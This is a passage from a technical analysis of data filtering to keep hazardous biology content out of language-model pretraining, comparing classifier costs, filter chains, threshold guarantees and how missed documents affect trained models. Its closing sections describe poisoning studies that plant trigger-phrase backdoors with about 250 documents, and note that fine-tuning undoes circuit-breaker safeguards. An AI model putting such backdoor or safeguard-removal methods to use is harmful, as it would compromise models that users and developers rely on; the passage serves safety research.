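At the assumed prices, the fastText run in *Ultra-FineWeb* was about three times cheaper than the small encoder run. *Ultra-FineWeb* lists 1,000 hours for fastText and 6,000 for the encoder, but the first figure is how long 80 CPUs ran in parallel (80,000 CPU-hours in total), and the second is total GPU-hours. Li and colleagues put the gap between fastText and ModernBERT at 50 times. Part of the reason their gap is larger is that ModernBERT is a larger encoder. FastText was also slow in the *Ultra-FineWeb* run, at about 52,000 tokens per second per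 CPU, probably because cleaning and tokenizing the text took much of the time.

The figures also differ in how much of each document the classifier processed. The encoder that Penedo and colleagues used accepts at most 512 tokens, so their 6,000 hours probably cover only the beginnings of longer pages. Processing whole pages might take about twice as long. *CCI3.0-HQ* gives a number of samples rather than tokens, so scaling its figure assumes that the samples are about as long as the documents in the example corpus.

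Essential AI shortened every document of more than 30,000 characters to its first 10,000 characters, its last 10,000 and a random 10,000-character section from the middle. This works well for judging a document's subject or quality, but screening can miss a target passage in the text that was left out. In a document of 90,000 characters, a short passage at a random position would have about a one in three chance of being in the text the classifier read. Reading every document in full would add roughly a tenth to the cost, because the average document in the dataset has about 1,020 tokens and the classifier read about 930 of them.

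### The 46-million-dollar estimate

Li and colleagues never ran a large model over all of FineWeb-Edu. They multiplied a cost of $0.0066 per sample by 6.95 billion samples, and gave the result as a reason to use cheaper classifiers. The cost per sample is the sum of three alternative setups:

- their original prompts, at $0.0035
- versions of those prompts that an automatic optimiser had improved, at $0.0014
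- a single prompt from another optimiser, at $0.0017

None of the setups was much more accurate than the others. Using only the cheapest would have cost about $9.7 million.

The samples also seem to be short, which makes the estimate hard to apply to other corpora. If together they make up the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, they average under 200 tokens. For the example corpus, the cheapest setup would cost about $560,000 if each document took one call at the same price. All three setups would cost about $18 million if the developer cut the documents into pieces of under 200 tokens. A single careful pass would probably cost closer to the lower figure, because the prompt and the answer account for much of the cost of a short sample.

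Even the lower figure is far above the cost of the other classifiers. Li and colleagues trained their model in 100 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost €4,000 at €5 per GPU-hour. The cheapest setup would have cost more than two thousand times as much.

### Labels and test runs

Producing the labels that train the classifier also takes compute. Essential AI labelled 104.6 million documents with the 32-billion-parameter model. At the speed it measured, this took at least 20,000 GPU-hours, more than a fifth of the time its small model needed for the other 23.6 billion documents. It could have used much less compute, since a classifier trained on 12 billion tokens of labelled text performed about as well as one trained on 82 billion. Penedo and colleagues used 460,000 labels, including those for testing. At Essential AI's speed for a 72-billion-parameter model, producing that many would take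 about 200 GPU-hours.

Testing a filter by training models on its output can take more compute than running it. Penedo and colleagues used an estimated 80,000 H100 GPU-hours to train over 70 small models while designing their whole cleaning process. According to *Ultra-FineWeb*, a single test that trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 GPU-hours.

Wang and colleagues reduced this to about 110 hours for *Ultra-FineWeb*. They took an almost fully trained model, trained it on 10 billion more tokens with the new data making up 30% of the mix, and measured how much its scores improved. This method is poorly suited to safety screening, because a developer who wants to know whether filtering keeps knowledge out of a model can't start from one already trained on the unfiltered text.

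### What a larger classifier buys

Essential AI's tests on mathematics indicate what happens when a topic is rare, since mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of the crawl. The company chose 42 math-heavy websites and measured what share of their pages each classifier found. It also measured what share of the whole crawl each classifier selected, which is the flag rate if mathematics is the target.

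| Classifier | Recall | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, threshold 0.5 | 74.6% | 3.8% |
| fastText, threshold 0.1 | 98.5% | 47.9% |
| 0.5B language model | 97.6% | 0.52% |
| 32B language model | 98.0% | 0.50% |

The fastText classifier had to flag almost half the crawl to find nearly all the mathematics, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model had to flag only about half a percent. In a corpus of 400 million documents, fastText would remove 192 million and the 0.5-billion-parameter model about 2 million. The 32-billion-parameter model did almost no better than the smaller model and, as set up for labelling, was 50 times slower.

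The table probably exaggerates fastText's weakness. Essential AI calls its fastText models simple baselines and left out two techniques that other teams have used to improve such models. The results also depend on the training labels. In a similar test on web pages about programming, fastText found only 25.2% of them. It had been trained on software documentation, but many of the test pages came from forums and question-and-answer sites. The test didn't cover mathematics outside specialist websites, where the large models may also do worse.

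Rathi and Radford compared classifiers of more similar sizes. Each classifier labeled single tokens as medical or not, in samples where half the tokens were medical. Rathi and Radford trained every scoring layer on the same labels and changed only the model underneath. The validation set mixed academic papers and web pages, and the test set contained only web pages.

| Model underneath | F1, validation | F1, test |
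|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-style encoder, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, trained on half medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same design at 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same design at 224 million (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Each pair has one model that reads left to right and one that reads right to left, and the scoring layer receives the output of both. If 224 million is the size of each model, as 61 million is in the smallest pair, the final classifier has about 450 million parameters, slightly more than ModernBERT-large. There is better evidence further up the table that a small model can beat a larger one. A 65-million-parameter encoder trained on the same kind of educational web text that Rathi and Radford planned to screen outperformed a general-purpose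 encoder six times its size.

On the validation set, changing the design and the training text raised F1 by 0.040, and making the models almost four times larger raised it by another 0.022. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably improve the training text and design before moving to a larger model. Rathi and Radford used about 80 training tokens per parameter, so training the final pair from scratch would take about a tenth as much compute as running it once over the example corpus.

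The classifiers with higher F1 scores were also better filters. Rathi and Radford set every classifier in the table to remove exactly 20% of tokens, then trained language models of up to 521 million parameters on what was left. For the same loss of ability on other text, the models trained on data filtered by the higher-scoring classifiers were worse at predicting medical text. Test scores were a better guide to filtering performance here than in Chen and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the test documents came from the corpus being filtered.

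## Running a cheap filter first and an expensive one second

A filter chain runs a filter that needs little compute over the whole corpus and sends only the documents it flags to a second filter that needs more. The chain removes a document only if both filters flag it. This makes it practical to use an accurate classifier as the second filter, because it processes only a small part of the corpus. But any target that the first filter misses stays in the training data, no matter how good the second filter is.

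### Cost and recall

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the cheap filter on one document, $c_2$ the cost of running the expensive one, and $f_1$ the share of documents that the cheap filter flags. The average cost per document is then

$$c_1 + f_1 c_2$$

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flags 8.42% of web documents. Running the cheapest prompted Gemini setup on every document in the example corpus would cost about $560,000, but running it only on documents flagged by a list with that flag rate would cost about $47,000. Chaining two filters is cheaper than running the expensive one alone only if $c_1 < (1-f_1)c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the cheap and expensive filters' costs per document and $f_1$ is the fraction the cheap filter flags. This condition can fail when the cheap filter is itself a language model, and *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) warns that such a chain can increase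 the total cost.

The saving also depends on how hard the target is to recognise. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) compared several kinds of chain on PubMed papers and found that all needed more calls to the large model when the question was harder to judge. Weapons-related virology is probably one of the harder targets because it overlaps with vaccine research.

The recall of a chain is the product of two rates:

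$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1}$$

$R_1$ is the first filter's recall, and $R_{2|1}$ is the second filter's recall on the targets it receives. Suppose a keyword list with 98.2% recall flags 8.42% of the example corpus. A classifier then catches 95% of the targets it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents.

| | Keyword list alone | List, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 720 | 2,684 |
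| Harmless documents removed | 33.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Precision | 0.12% | 2.2% |

Adding the classifier saves 32 million harmless documents but nearly quadruples the number of missed targets. Even a perfect classifier would leave in the corpus the 720 targets that the list misses. Longer chains miss more targets. For example, three filters that each catch 98% of the targets they receive have a combined recall of 94%.

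Doctors have the same problem when they order a scan only after a positive blood test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that adding a test can make a sequence perform worse overall. Anthropic's abandoned second filtering step may be an example.

A developer can reduce the number of missed targets by giving the cheap filter two thresholds, as *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes for filtering with language models. The chain removes documents above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends only the rest to the expensive filter. If half of the targets that the cheap filter catches score above the upper threshold, the expensive filter's 5% miss rate applies only to the other half, and the chain misses 1,702 targets instead of 2,684. However, the chain also removes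 every harmless document above the upper threshold.

### Removing what either filter flags

A developer who cares more about recall could remove every document that at least one of the filters flags. The expensive filter then processes everything the cheap one didn't flag, at an average cost of $c_1 + (1-f_1)c_2$. With the keyword list as the cheap filter, the classifier runs on about 92% of the corpus.

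In return, a target gets through only if both filters miss it. If the list misses 1.8% of targets, the classifier misses 5%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.09%, or 36 of the 40,000 targets. The true number is probably much higher, because an unusual target, such as a chatty forum post, could easily get past both filters.

The table shows how much depends on these shared misses. The classifier misses 2,000 targets in every row when run on the whole corpus.

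| Targets that both filters miss | Missed if both must flag a document | Missed if either can flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (independent errors) | 2,684 | 36 |
| 360 | 2,360 | 360 |
| 720 (the classifier misses everything the list misses) | 2,000 | 720 |

In the last row, running the classifier on the rest of the corpus finds no additional targets. Medical researchers handle this by adding a covariance term, which measures how far the errors of two tests go together. A study of a sheep disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the formulas for two tests with recalls $R_1$ and $R_2$:

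$$R_{\text{both}} = R_1R_2 + \text{cov}, \qquad R_{\text{either}} = 1 - \big((1-R_1)(1-R_2) + \text{cov}\big)$$

Shared misses therefore slightly improve a chain's recall, but shared false positives reduce its precision. Suppose the classifier would wrongly flag 1% of all harmless documents. If the two filters' errors are independent, the chain would remove only the roughly 336,000 of these documents that also contain the keywords. If all of them contain the keywords, as they might if most are virology papers, it would remove all 4 million.

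Multiplying two filters' error rates assumes that their errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that researchers often make this assumption to simplify the mathematics, and that test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' results depend on each other. The assumption looks especially doubtful for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is larger for more accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. Its main evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the overlap between document filters could be larger or smaller.

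A developer has to run both filters on the same labelled targets, including those the cheap filter misses, to measure the overlap. Testing the expensive filter only on documents the cheap one flagged can overstate its recall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second has a higher recall on cases the first caught than on cases it missed.

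### The Deep Ignorance chain

O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from the 15,231 target papers in their training set. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick out scientific terms from each paper that were unlikely to appear in general text. They kept a term only if the model confirmed, in a second round, that the term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped any term if less than 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in target papers. The training set had almost four general biology papers for every target paper, so a term at this cutoff appeared about 2.6 times as often per target paper as per general biology paper. The final list had 6,178 terms.

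Documents that contained at least two of these terms went on to the classifier. The rest, 91.58% of documents in the pretraining corpus (about 375 million), stayed in without being classified. That share was 90.64% in the annealing data, which had more science.

The classifier was a ModernBERT-large model fine-tuned on 198,184 documents. When a document exceeded the classifier's length limit, O'Brien and colleagues split it into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. This helps catch a short dangerous passage in a long text, but it also gives a long document more chances to be wrongly flagged. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-chunk book would have up to about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged.

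The threshold had a large effect on how many of the flagged annealing documents the classifier put back:

| Filter | Annealing documents removed | Share of the list's flags put back |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 9.36% (8.3 million) | None |
| List, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% (4.4 million) | 47% |
| List, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% (1.8 million) | 78% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the chain removed 0.94% of documents in the pretraining corpus, or 11% of those the list had flagged. Llama had labelled about the same share of flagged pages as targets, so the classifier seems to have roughly matched its labeller's rate at that threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for their main filtered models to miss as few targets as possible. For one of those models, they filtered the pretraining data with the list alone and used the chain only on the annealing data.

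The lower threshold produced some odd false positives. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen removed documents from each of several sources. These documents include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering. The researchers say their filters probably have high false positive rates, but they didn't measure either filter's accuracy on the real corpora because labelling enough documents would have been too hard.

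The two filters probably also miss some of the same targets. Llama chose the keywords from the target papers. The classifier was trained on those papers, rewritten copies of them, and web pages that the keyword list had flagged and Llama had labelled. If Llama failed to recognise some kind of target, both filters would probably miss it. Running the classifier on the other 375 million documents might therefore have found fewer of the missing targets than its test scores suggest.

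### Where the computation went

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that building the filter chain and running it on both datasets took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

| Job | Operations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic text | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
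| Classifying flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Classifying flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

About two thirds of the computation went on producing labels and synthetic text, before the chain had screened any documents. A developer who used the same classifier to screen a corpus ten times as large wouldn't have to repeat this work, so it would make up a much smaller share of the total.

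The largest item is uncertain because O'Brien and colleagues say in one place that an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the papers and in another that a 70-billion-parameter model did. The table uses the larger model. If the smaller one rewrote the papers, the total would fall to about 0.46% of training, and preparing the text and labels would account for about 40% of that total.

Labelling with Llama took a lot of computation per document, but far less in total than using Llama as the filter would have. If the labelling figure covers only the roughly 75,000 web pages, Llama needed about 300 times as many operations per page as the classifier. Having Llama judge all 34.5 million flagged pretraining documents would have taken about 65% as much computation as training the model.

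The list saved less classifier work than its flag rate suggests. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token, the pretraining figure implies that the classifier processed about 88 billion tokens, or 18% of the corpus, though the list flagged only 8.42% of documents. Flagged documents seem to have been about twice as long as average, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain two of the terms. The share of tokens that the first filter flags is therefore a better basis for estimating the compute a chain needs than the share of documents.

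Running the classifier on all 550 billion tokens would have raised the compute used for filtering from 0.83% to about 2% of training compute. These percentages depend on how one counts training compute. O'Brien and colleagues used 8.32 operations per parameter for each token, largely because they repeated some calculations to save memory. With the usual figure of 6, the two-stage filter's share would have been about 1.2%.

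### Why the GPU-hours look so different

The end-to-end filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training took about 15,600, so filtering used 18% as many GPU-hours as training, but 0.83% as many operations.

O'Brien and colleagues say the main filtering run didn't use any large language models, so the 2,880 hours probably leave out the labelling and synthetic text that the operation count includes. The classifier itself needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That would have taken only 38 GPU-hours at the speed the GPUs reached in training, about 558 trillion operations per second.

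Most of the difference is probably time when the GPUs were idle or working slowly. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and isn't in the operation count, but it takes time, as do loading, tokenizing and saving hundreds of millions of documents. If the GPUs were reserved throughout, each hour of this work adds 80 GPU-hours. Small models also tend to use GPUs inefficiently, especially when documents vary in length. O'Brien and colleagues don't break down the time, so it isn't clear how much each factor mattered.

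A developer paying by the hour could run the keyword search on cheaper machines and rent GPUs only for the flagged documents. At the speed Essential AI reached with its small model and a scoring layer, classifying those documents would take about 120 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the training time.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Several methods from database research use a limited number of expensive labels to choose the cheap filter's threshold, and guarantee a minimum recall or precision with a stated probability. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, developed one called SUPG, partly for biologists who wanted to find hummingbirds in nine months of video. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 frames showed one. The biologists wanted at least 90% recall, with no more than a 5% chance of falling short. For a recall target γ and a failure probability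 δ, the requirement is

$$\Pr(\text{recall} \geq \gamma) \geq 1-\delta$$

A simpler approach is to label a random sample and choose the highest threshold that catches 90% of the targets in it. By chance, the same threshold will often catch fewer than 90% of the targets in the full dataset. When Kang and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on each of several datasets, it fell short of the required recall in up to half of the runs, and recall was sometimes as low as 20%.

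SUPG adds a margin for sampling error and finds more targets to label:

1. The cheap filter scores every document.
2. The method draws a sample for labelling, with each document's chance proportional to the square root of its score. It spreads a tenth of the sampling weight evenly over all documents in case the scores are misleading.
3. It gives less weight to labels from documents that had a higher chance of selection, so that the sample represents the whole dataset.
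4. It finds the threshold that meets the recall target in the sample, estimates how far off the sample could be, and lowers the threshold to allow for this.
5. It selects every document above the threshold, plus any targets it found while labelling.

Step 4 relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) introduced BARGAIN, which replaces the approximation with a statistical test that is valid for any sample size. To show why this matters, they relabelled about 100 images in a test dataset as positives, including some with very low scores. SUPG then missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs, although it was supposed to miss it in at most 10%.

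Both methods can also guarantee precision, which is easier when targets are rare because the labels can come from high-scoring documents. To meet both a recall and a precision target, *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) suggests first selecting documents with guaranteed recall, then having the expensive labeller check every selected document. This is a filter chain whose first filter has guaranteed recall.

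Many of these methods also offer an accuracy target, but it is nearly useless for screening because a filter that flags nothing would meet it. In one of Zeighami and colleagues' tests, only 0.1% of the images were positives, and BARGAIN met a 90% accuracy target while leaving 99.9% of the images to the cheap model.

### Why rare targets weaken the guarantee

On the same images, Zeighami and colleagues asked for 90% recall with a budget of 400 labels. The version of BARGAIN with the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1%, the same as the share of targets in the dataset. A random sample of 400 usually contained no targets, so it provided no evidence that the method could safely leave anything out.

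They also offer a relaxed version, which had a precision of 97.8%. It guarantees recall only in the part of the score range where targets are reasonably common, at least 2% of documents in these tests. This worked well on their real datasets, where nearly all the targets had high scores. In the example corpus, only 0.12% of the documents that the keyword list flags are targets, so a 2% cutoff could exclude many of them from the guarantee. The excluded targets would tend to be the unusual ones that a developer most needs to know about. A lower cutoff would cover more targets but take more labels to check.

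Zeighami and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad class of methods. It covers any method that is more likely to sample documents with higher scores and guarantees at least 50% recall on every possible dataset. If π is the prevalence and the method uses $k$ labels, then

$$\Pr(\text{precision} \leq \pi) \geq (1-\pi)^k - \delta$$

In the example corpus, with a 5% failure probability, a method that uses 1,000 labels has at least an 85% chance of doing no better than deleting documents at random, and one that uses 10,000 labels has at least a 32% chance. This minimum falls to zero at about 30,000 labels, but a random sample of that size would contain only about three targets.

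Setting a useful threshold takes many more labels. Suppose a developer labels random documents and sets the threshold just below the lowest-scoring target found. If the sample contains $m$ targets, the chance that recall is below 95% is at most about $0.95^m$, which falls below 5% when $m$ is 59. Finding 59 targets would take about 590,000 labels. These would cost only about $830 with the cheapest Gemini setup, but an expert who took one minute per document would need almost 10,000 hours. With the Gemini labels, though, the guarantee covers only documents that the model would label as targets.

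Sampling only from documents that a keyword list has flagged would reduce the number of labels needed to about 51,000, because targets are about 12 times as common there. The guarantee would then cover only the classifier's recall on those documents. It would not account for the 720 targets that the list missed, or establish how many there really were.

A threshold can also stop working when the data changes. Kang and colleagues used every label in a set of ordinary photographs to choose a threshold with 95% recall, but recall fell to 54% when they applied it to foggy versions of similar photographs. SUPG met the target with a limited number of new labels from the foggy images. A developer who moves from one web crawl to another, or from web pages to scientific papers, would likewise need to label new documents and set the threshold again.

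## What missed documents do to the trained model

The example filter leaves 800 target documents in a corpus of 400 million. Whether a developer can accept that depends on how much a model learns from those documents, which also affects every later choice, including the threshold and how many retained documents to check. Some researchers have trained models on screened text and tested what the models had learned. Others have deliberately left in a known amount of target text. Their results differ, partly because they studied different kinds of learning.

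### The share of misses and their number

Harm could grow with the share of target documents that a filter misses. If so, a filter with 98% recall would protect a large model about as well as a small one, because a model with a larger corpus is trained on more missed documents but also on more of everything else.

Alternatively, harm could depend on the absolute number of missed documents. A few hundred might then be enough to teach a model something regardless of the corpus's size, and filters would have to miss a smaller share of these documents as corpora grew. Prevalence is held at 1 in 10,000 throughout the table.

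| Corpus | Targets | Misses at 98% recall | Recall needed to miss only 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | 40,000 | 800 | 98% |
| 5 trillion tokens | 400,000 | 8,000 | 99.8% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 1,200,000 | 24,000 | 99.93% |

A hypothetical example shows how the two can interact. Suppose the 40,000 targets in the example corpus contain 1,000 separate facts, each in 40 documents, and the filter misses 2% of the documents at random. About 55% of the facts then survive in at least one document. If a model can learn a fact from one document, the filter has failed for more than half of them. If learning a fact takes five documents, the filter has failed for only about 1 in 1,000.

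In a corpus ten times larger, each fact appears in 400 target documents. The filter still misses 2% of them, but about 90% of the facts now survive in five or more documents. Real misses would be less evenly spread because a classifier tends to miss similar documents. Some facts might survive in most of their documents and others in none.

### What the Deep Ignorance models knew

O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one. Where they used the filter chain on the annealing data, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

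Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder subsets. One has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions for which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculate how probable each answer is under the model and count the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score about 25% on either subset.

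In the table below, "list" means the keyword list alone and "chain" means the list followed by the classifier at its lower threshold. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
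| List | Chain | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Chain | Chain | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Chain | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have retained some of the knowledge or used general knowledge of biology to rule out wrong answers.

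The four filters' scores are too close to rank them. With 868 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 percentage points, and the table has only one model for each combination. The chain kept many documents that the list would have removed, so it must have missed at least as many targets as the list did, yet the scores hardly changed. Perhaps few of the restored documents were targets, or perhaps a model of this size learns little from a few more targets. O'Brien and colleagues didn't know how many targets each filter had missed, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

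Filtering did little harm to general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Two of the filtered models had higher averages, mostly because of one reading test, LAMBADA, on which the list-then-chain model's score rose from 47% to 54%.

### Further training and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues used every target paper twice in the fine-tuning that these models resisted, for a total of 305 million tokens. That is roughly 300 times the million or so tokens in the example corpus's 800 missed documents. This suggests that those documents, scattered through pretraining, would teach a model of this size little about the subject. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning usually changes a model more gently than pretraining does.

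Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 305 million tokens is still not very much, since anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands. They think obtaining good training text would be harder.

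The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers to test how far information in the prompt restores the ability. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt.

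Reducing misses may therefore achieve little if the model has a search tool and the same documents are easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for those documents directly, so the model's help would be limited. They also suggest that a company running a closed model could use this weakness by giving vetted users, and no one else, access to a database of sensitive papers.

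### Leaving in a known amount of Spanish

Measuring the effect of misses directly requires a corpus in which every target has a correct label. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made one from TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories. They translated the stories into Spanish, mixed the two languages, and treated Spanish as the material to remove. They then trained 64-million-parameter models with different shares of the Spanish left in.

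The experiment measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. A model trained on text with all the Spanish removed had a high loss on Spanish. The loss dropped quickly when the filter missed even 1% of the Spanish, so a filter with 99% recall provided much less benefit than a perfect one.

That result probably overstates the danger for a corpus with rare targets. Shilov and colleagues' figures imply that about 720 million of the 1.2 billion tokens were Spanish. Missing 1% of those left about 7 million, or 1.5% of the retained text. In the example corpus, the missed documents make up about 0.0002% of the retained text, a share several thousand times smaller. The absolute amounts are much closer, at 7 million and 1 million tokens.

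Spanish may also be unusually easy to learn from a small sample. Every Spanish story repeats the same common words and grammar, so a model trained on almost any 1% of the stories learns much of what it would learn from the other 99%. Virology papers share vocabulary too, but a method described in one may appear in few others.

### Confining what the model learns

Shilov and colleagues used this experiment to test an alternative to filtering, called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of small adjustments that a piece of text would make to a model's parameters. The method keeps all the text in the corpus but restricts which parameters the target text can adjust. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer. Training then worked as follows:

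1. Text labelled as Spanish adjusts only the reserved parameters.
2. For text confidently labelled as English, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. Text without a confident label trains the whole network in the normal way.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

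Missed Spanish text falls under the third step and could train either part of the network, but it mostly trains the reserved part, which already handles Spanish. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. To check it, they measured the adjustments that unlabelled text would make, and found that Spanish text would adjust the reserved parameters much more than English text would. The difference was smaller in the rest of the network, so they think the direction of the adjustments matters as well as their size.

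The study measured leakage by comparing each masked model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label, the masked model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, about 0.7% of the missed text leaked into the rest of the network. With ordinary filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

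The method makes training less efficient. In the Spanish experiment, the masked model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. The efficiency loss was smaller in a more realistic test, in which Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They report the loss as 5% of training compute in one place and 6% in another. Even 5% is about six times the compute that O'Brien and colleagues' filter chain used, as a share of training.

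In the Wikipedia test, the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and included its natural mistakes. For the same level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, and also worse than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. These models are too small for tests such as WMDP, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, so the results don't show how well masking would work for a large model and a very rare target.

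A developer who uses masking also has to train on the dangerous text, and the model retains what it learned from that text until the last step. Shilov and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since one training run could produce a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The full version would also be a more valuable target for theft.

### Random labelling errors

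Rathi and Radford tested errors in both directions. They took the decisions of their best token classifier and flipped each one with a fixed probability, so some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. The classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. If $r$ is the probability of a flip, the total error rate is

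$$1 - 0.89(1-r) - 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r$$

Flipping 5% of the decisions therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times more compute a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown shrank as a power law as the error rate rose, so doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the slowdown by the same factor as doubling it from 20% to 40%. A small increase in the error rate therefore weakens the filter most when the rate is low.

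This agrees with the Spanish result, but neither experiment closely matches the mistakes of a real document filter. Random misses leave in some documents of every kind, whereas a classifier might remove every research paper on a technique and keep every forum thread about it. The errors in Rathi and Radford's experiment also put back scattered single tokens, often without the surrounding medical text. A missed document contains whole explanations, so the same amount of missed text could teach the model more.

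### Whether larger models need better filters

The strongest evidence that the absolute number of documents matters comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

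Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but planting 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues had expected that more clean text could dilute the planted documents, but that larger models would learn from fewer examples. These effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data, although the model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on planted text.

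If ordinary knowledge worked the same way, the example filter would be far too weak, because it misses more than three times the 250 documents that were enough for a trigger. To miss fewer than 250, the filter would need recall above 99.4%, or above 99.94% in a corpus ten times larger. Shilov and colleagues cite the poisoning results to argue that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers.

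Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing single tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, so with the same filter it should have seen about 30 times as many missed medical tokens. Yet the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones as they grew. They should have caught up if a fixed number of missed tokens were enough to teach medicine.

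Filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, but more slowly than the unfiltered models Rathi and Radford compared them with. A large filtered model can therefore be better at medicine than a small filtered one, even though it has fallen further behind the unfiltered models. A developer worried about misuse needs to know what the model can do, and the slowdown can be misleadingly reassuring about that.

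Neither study included models as large as the largest current ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses. They suggest testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Planted triggers and ordinary knowledge

The poisoning result is a doubtful guide to how many missed documents are tolerable. All 250 planted documents teach one simple association, and the attacker writes them for that purpose. The trigger phrase is rare, so almost nothing in the clean text teaches the model a different response to it. Missed documents may each cover a different part of a subject, and they usually weren't written to be easy for a language model to learn from.

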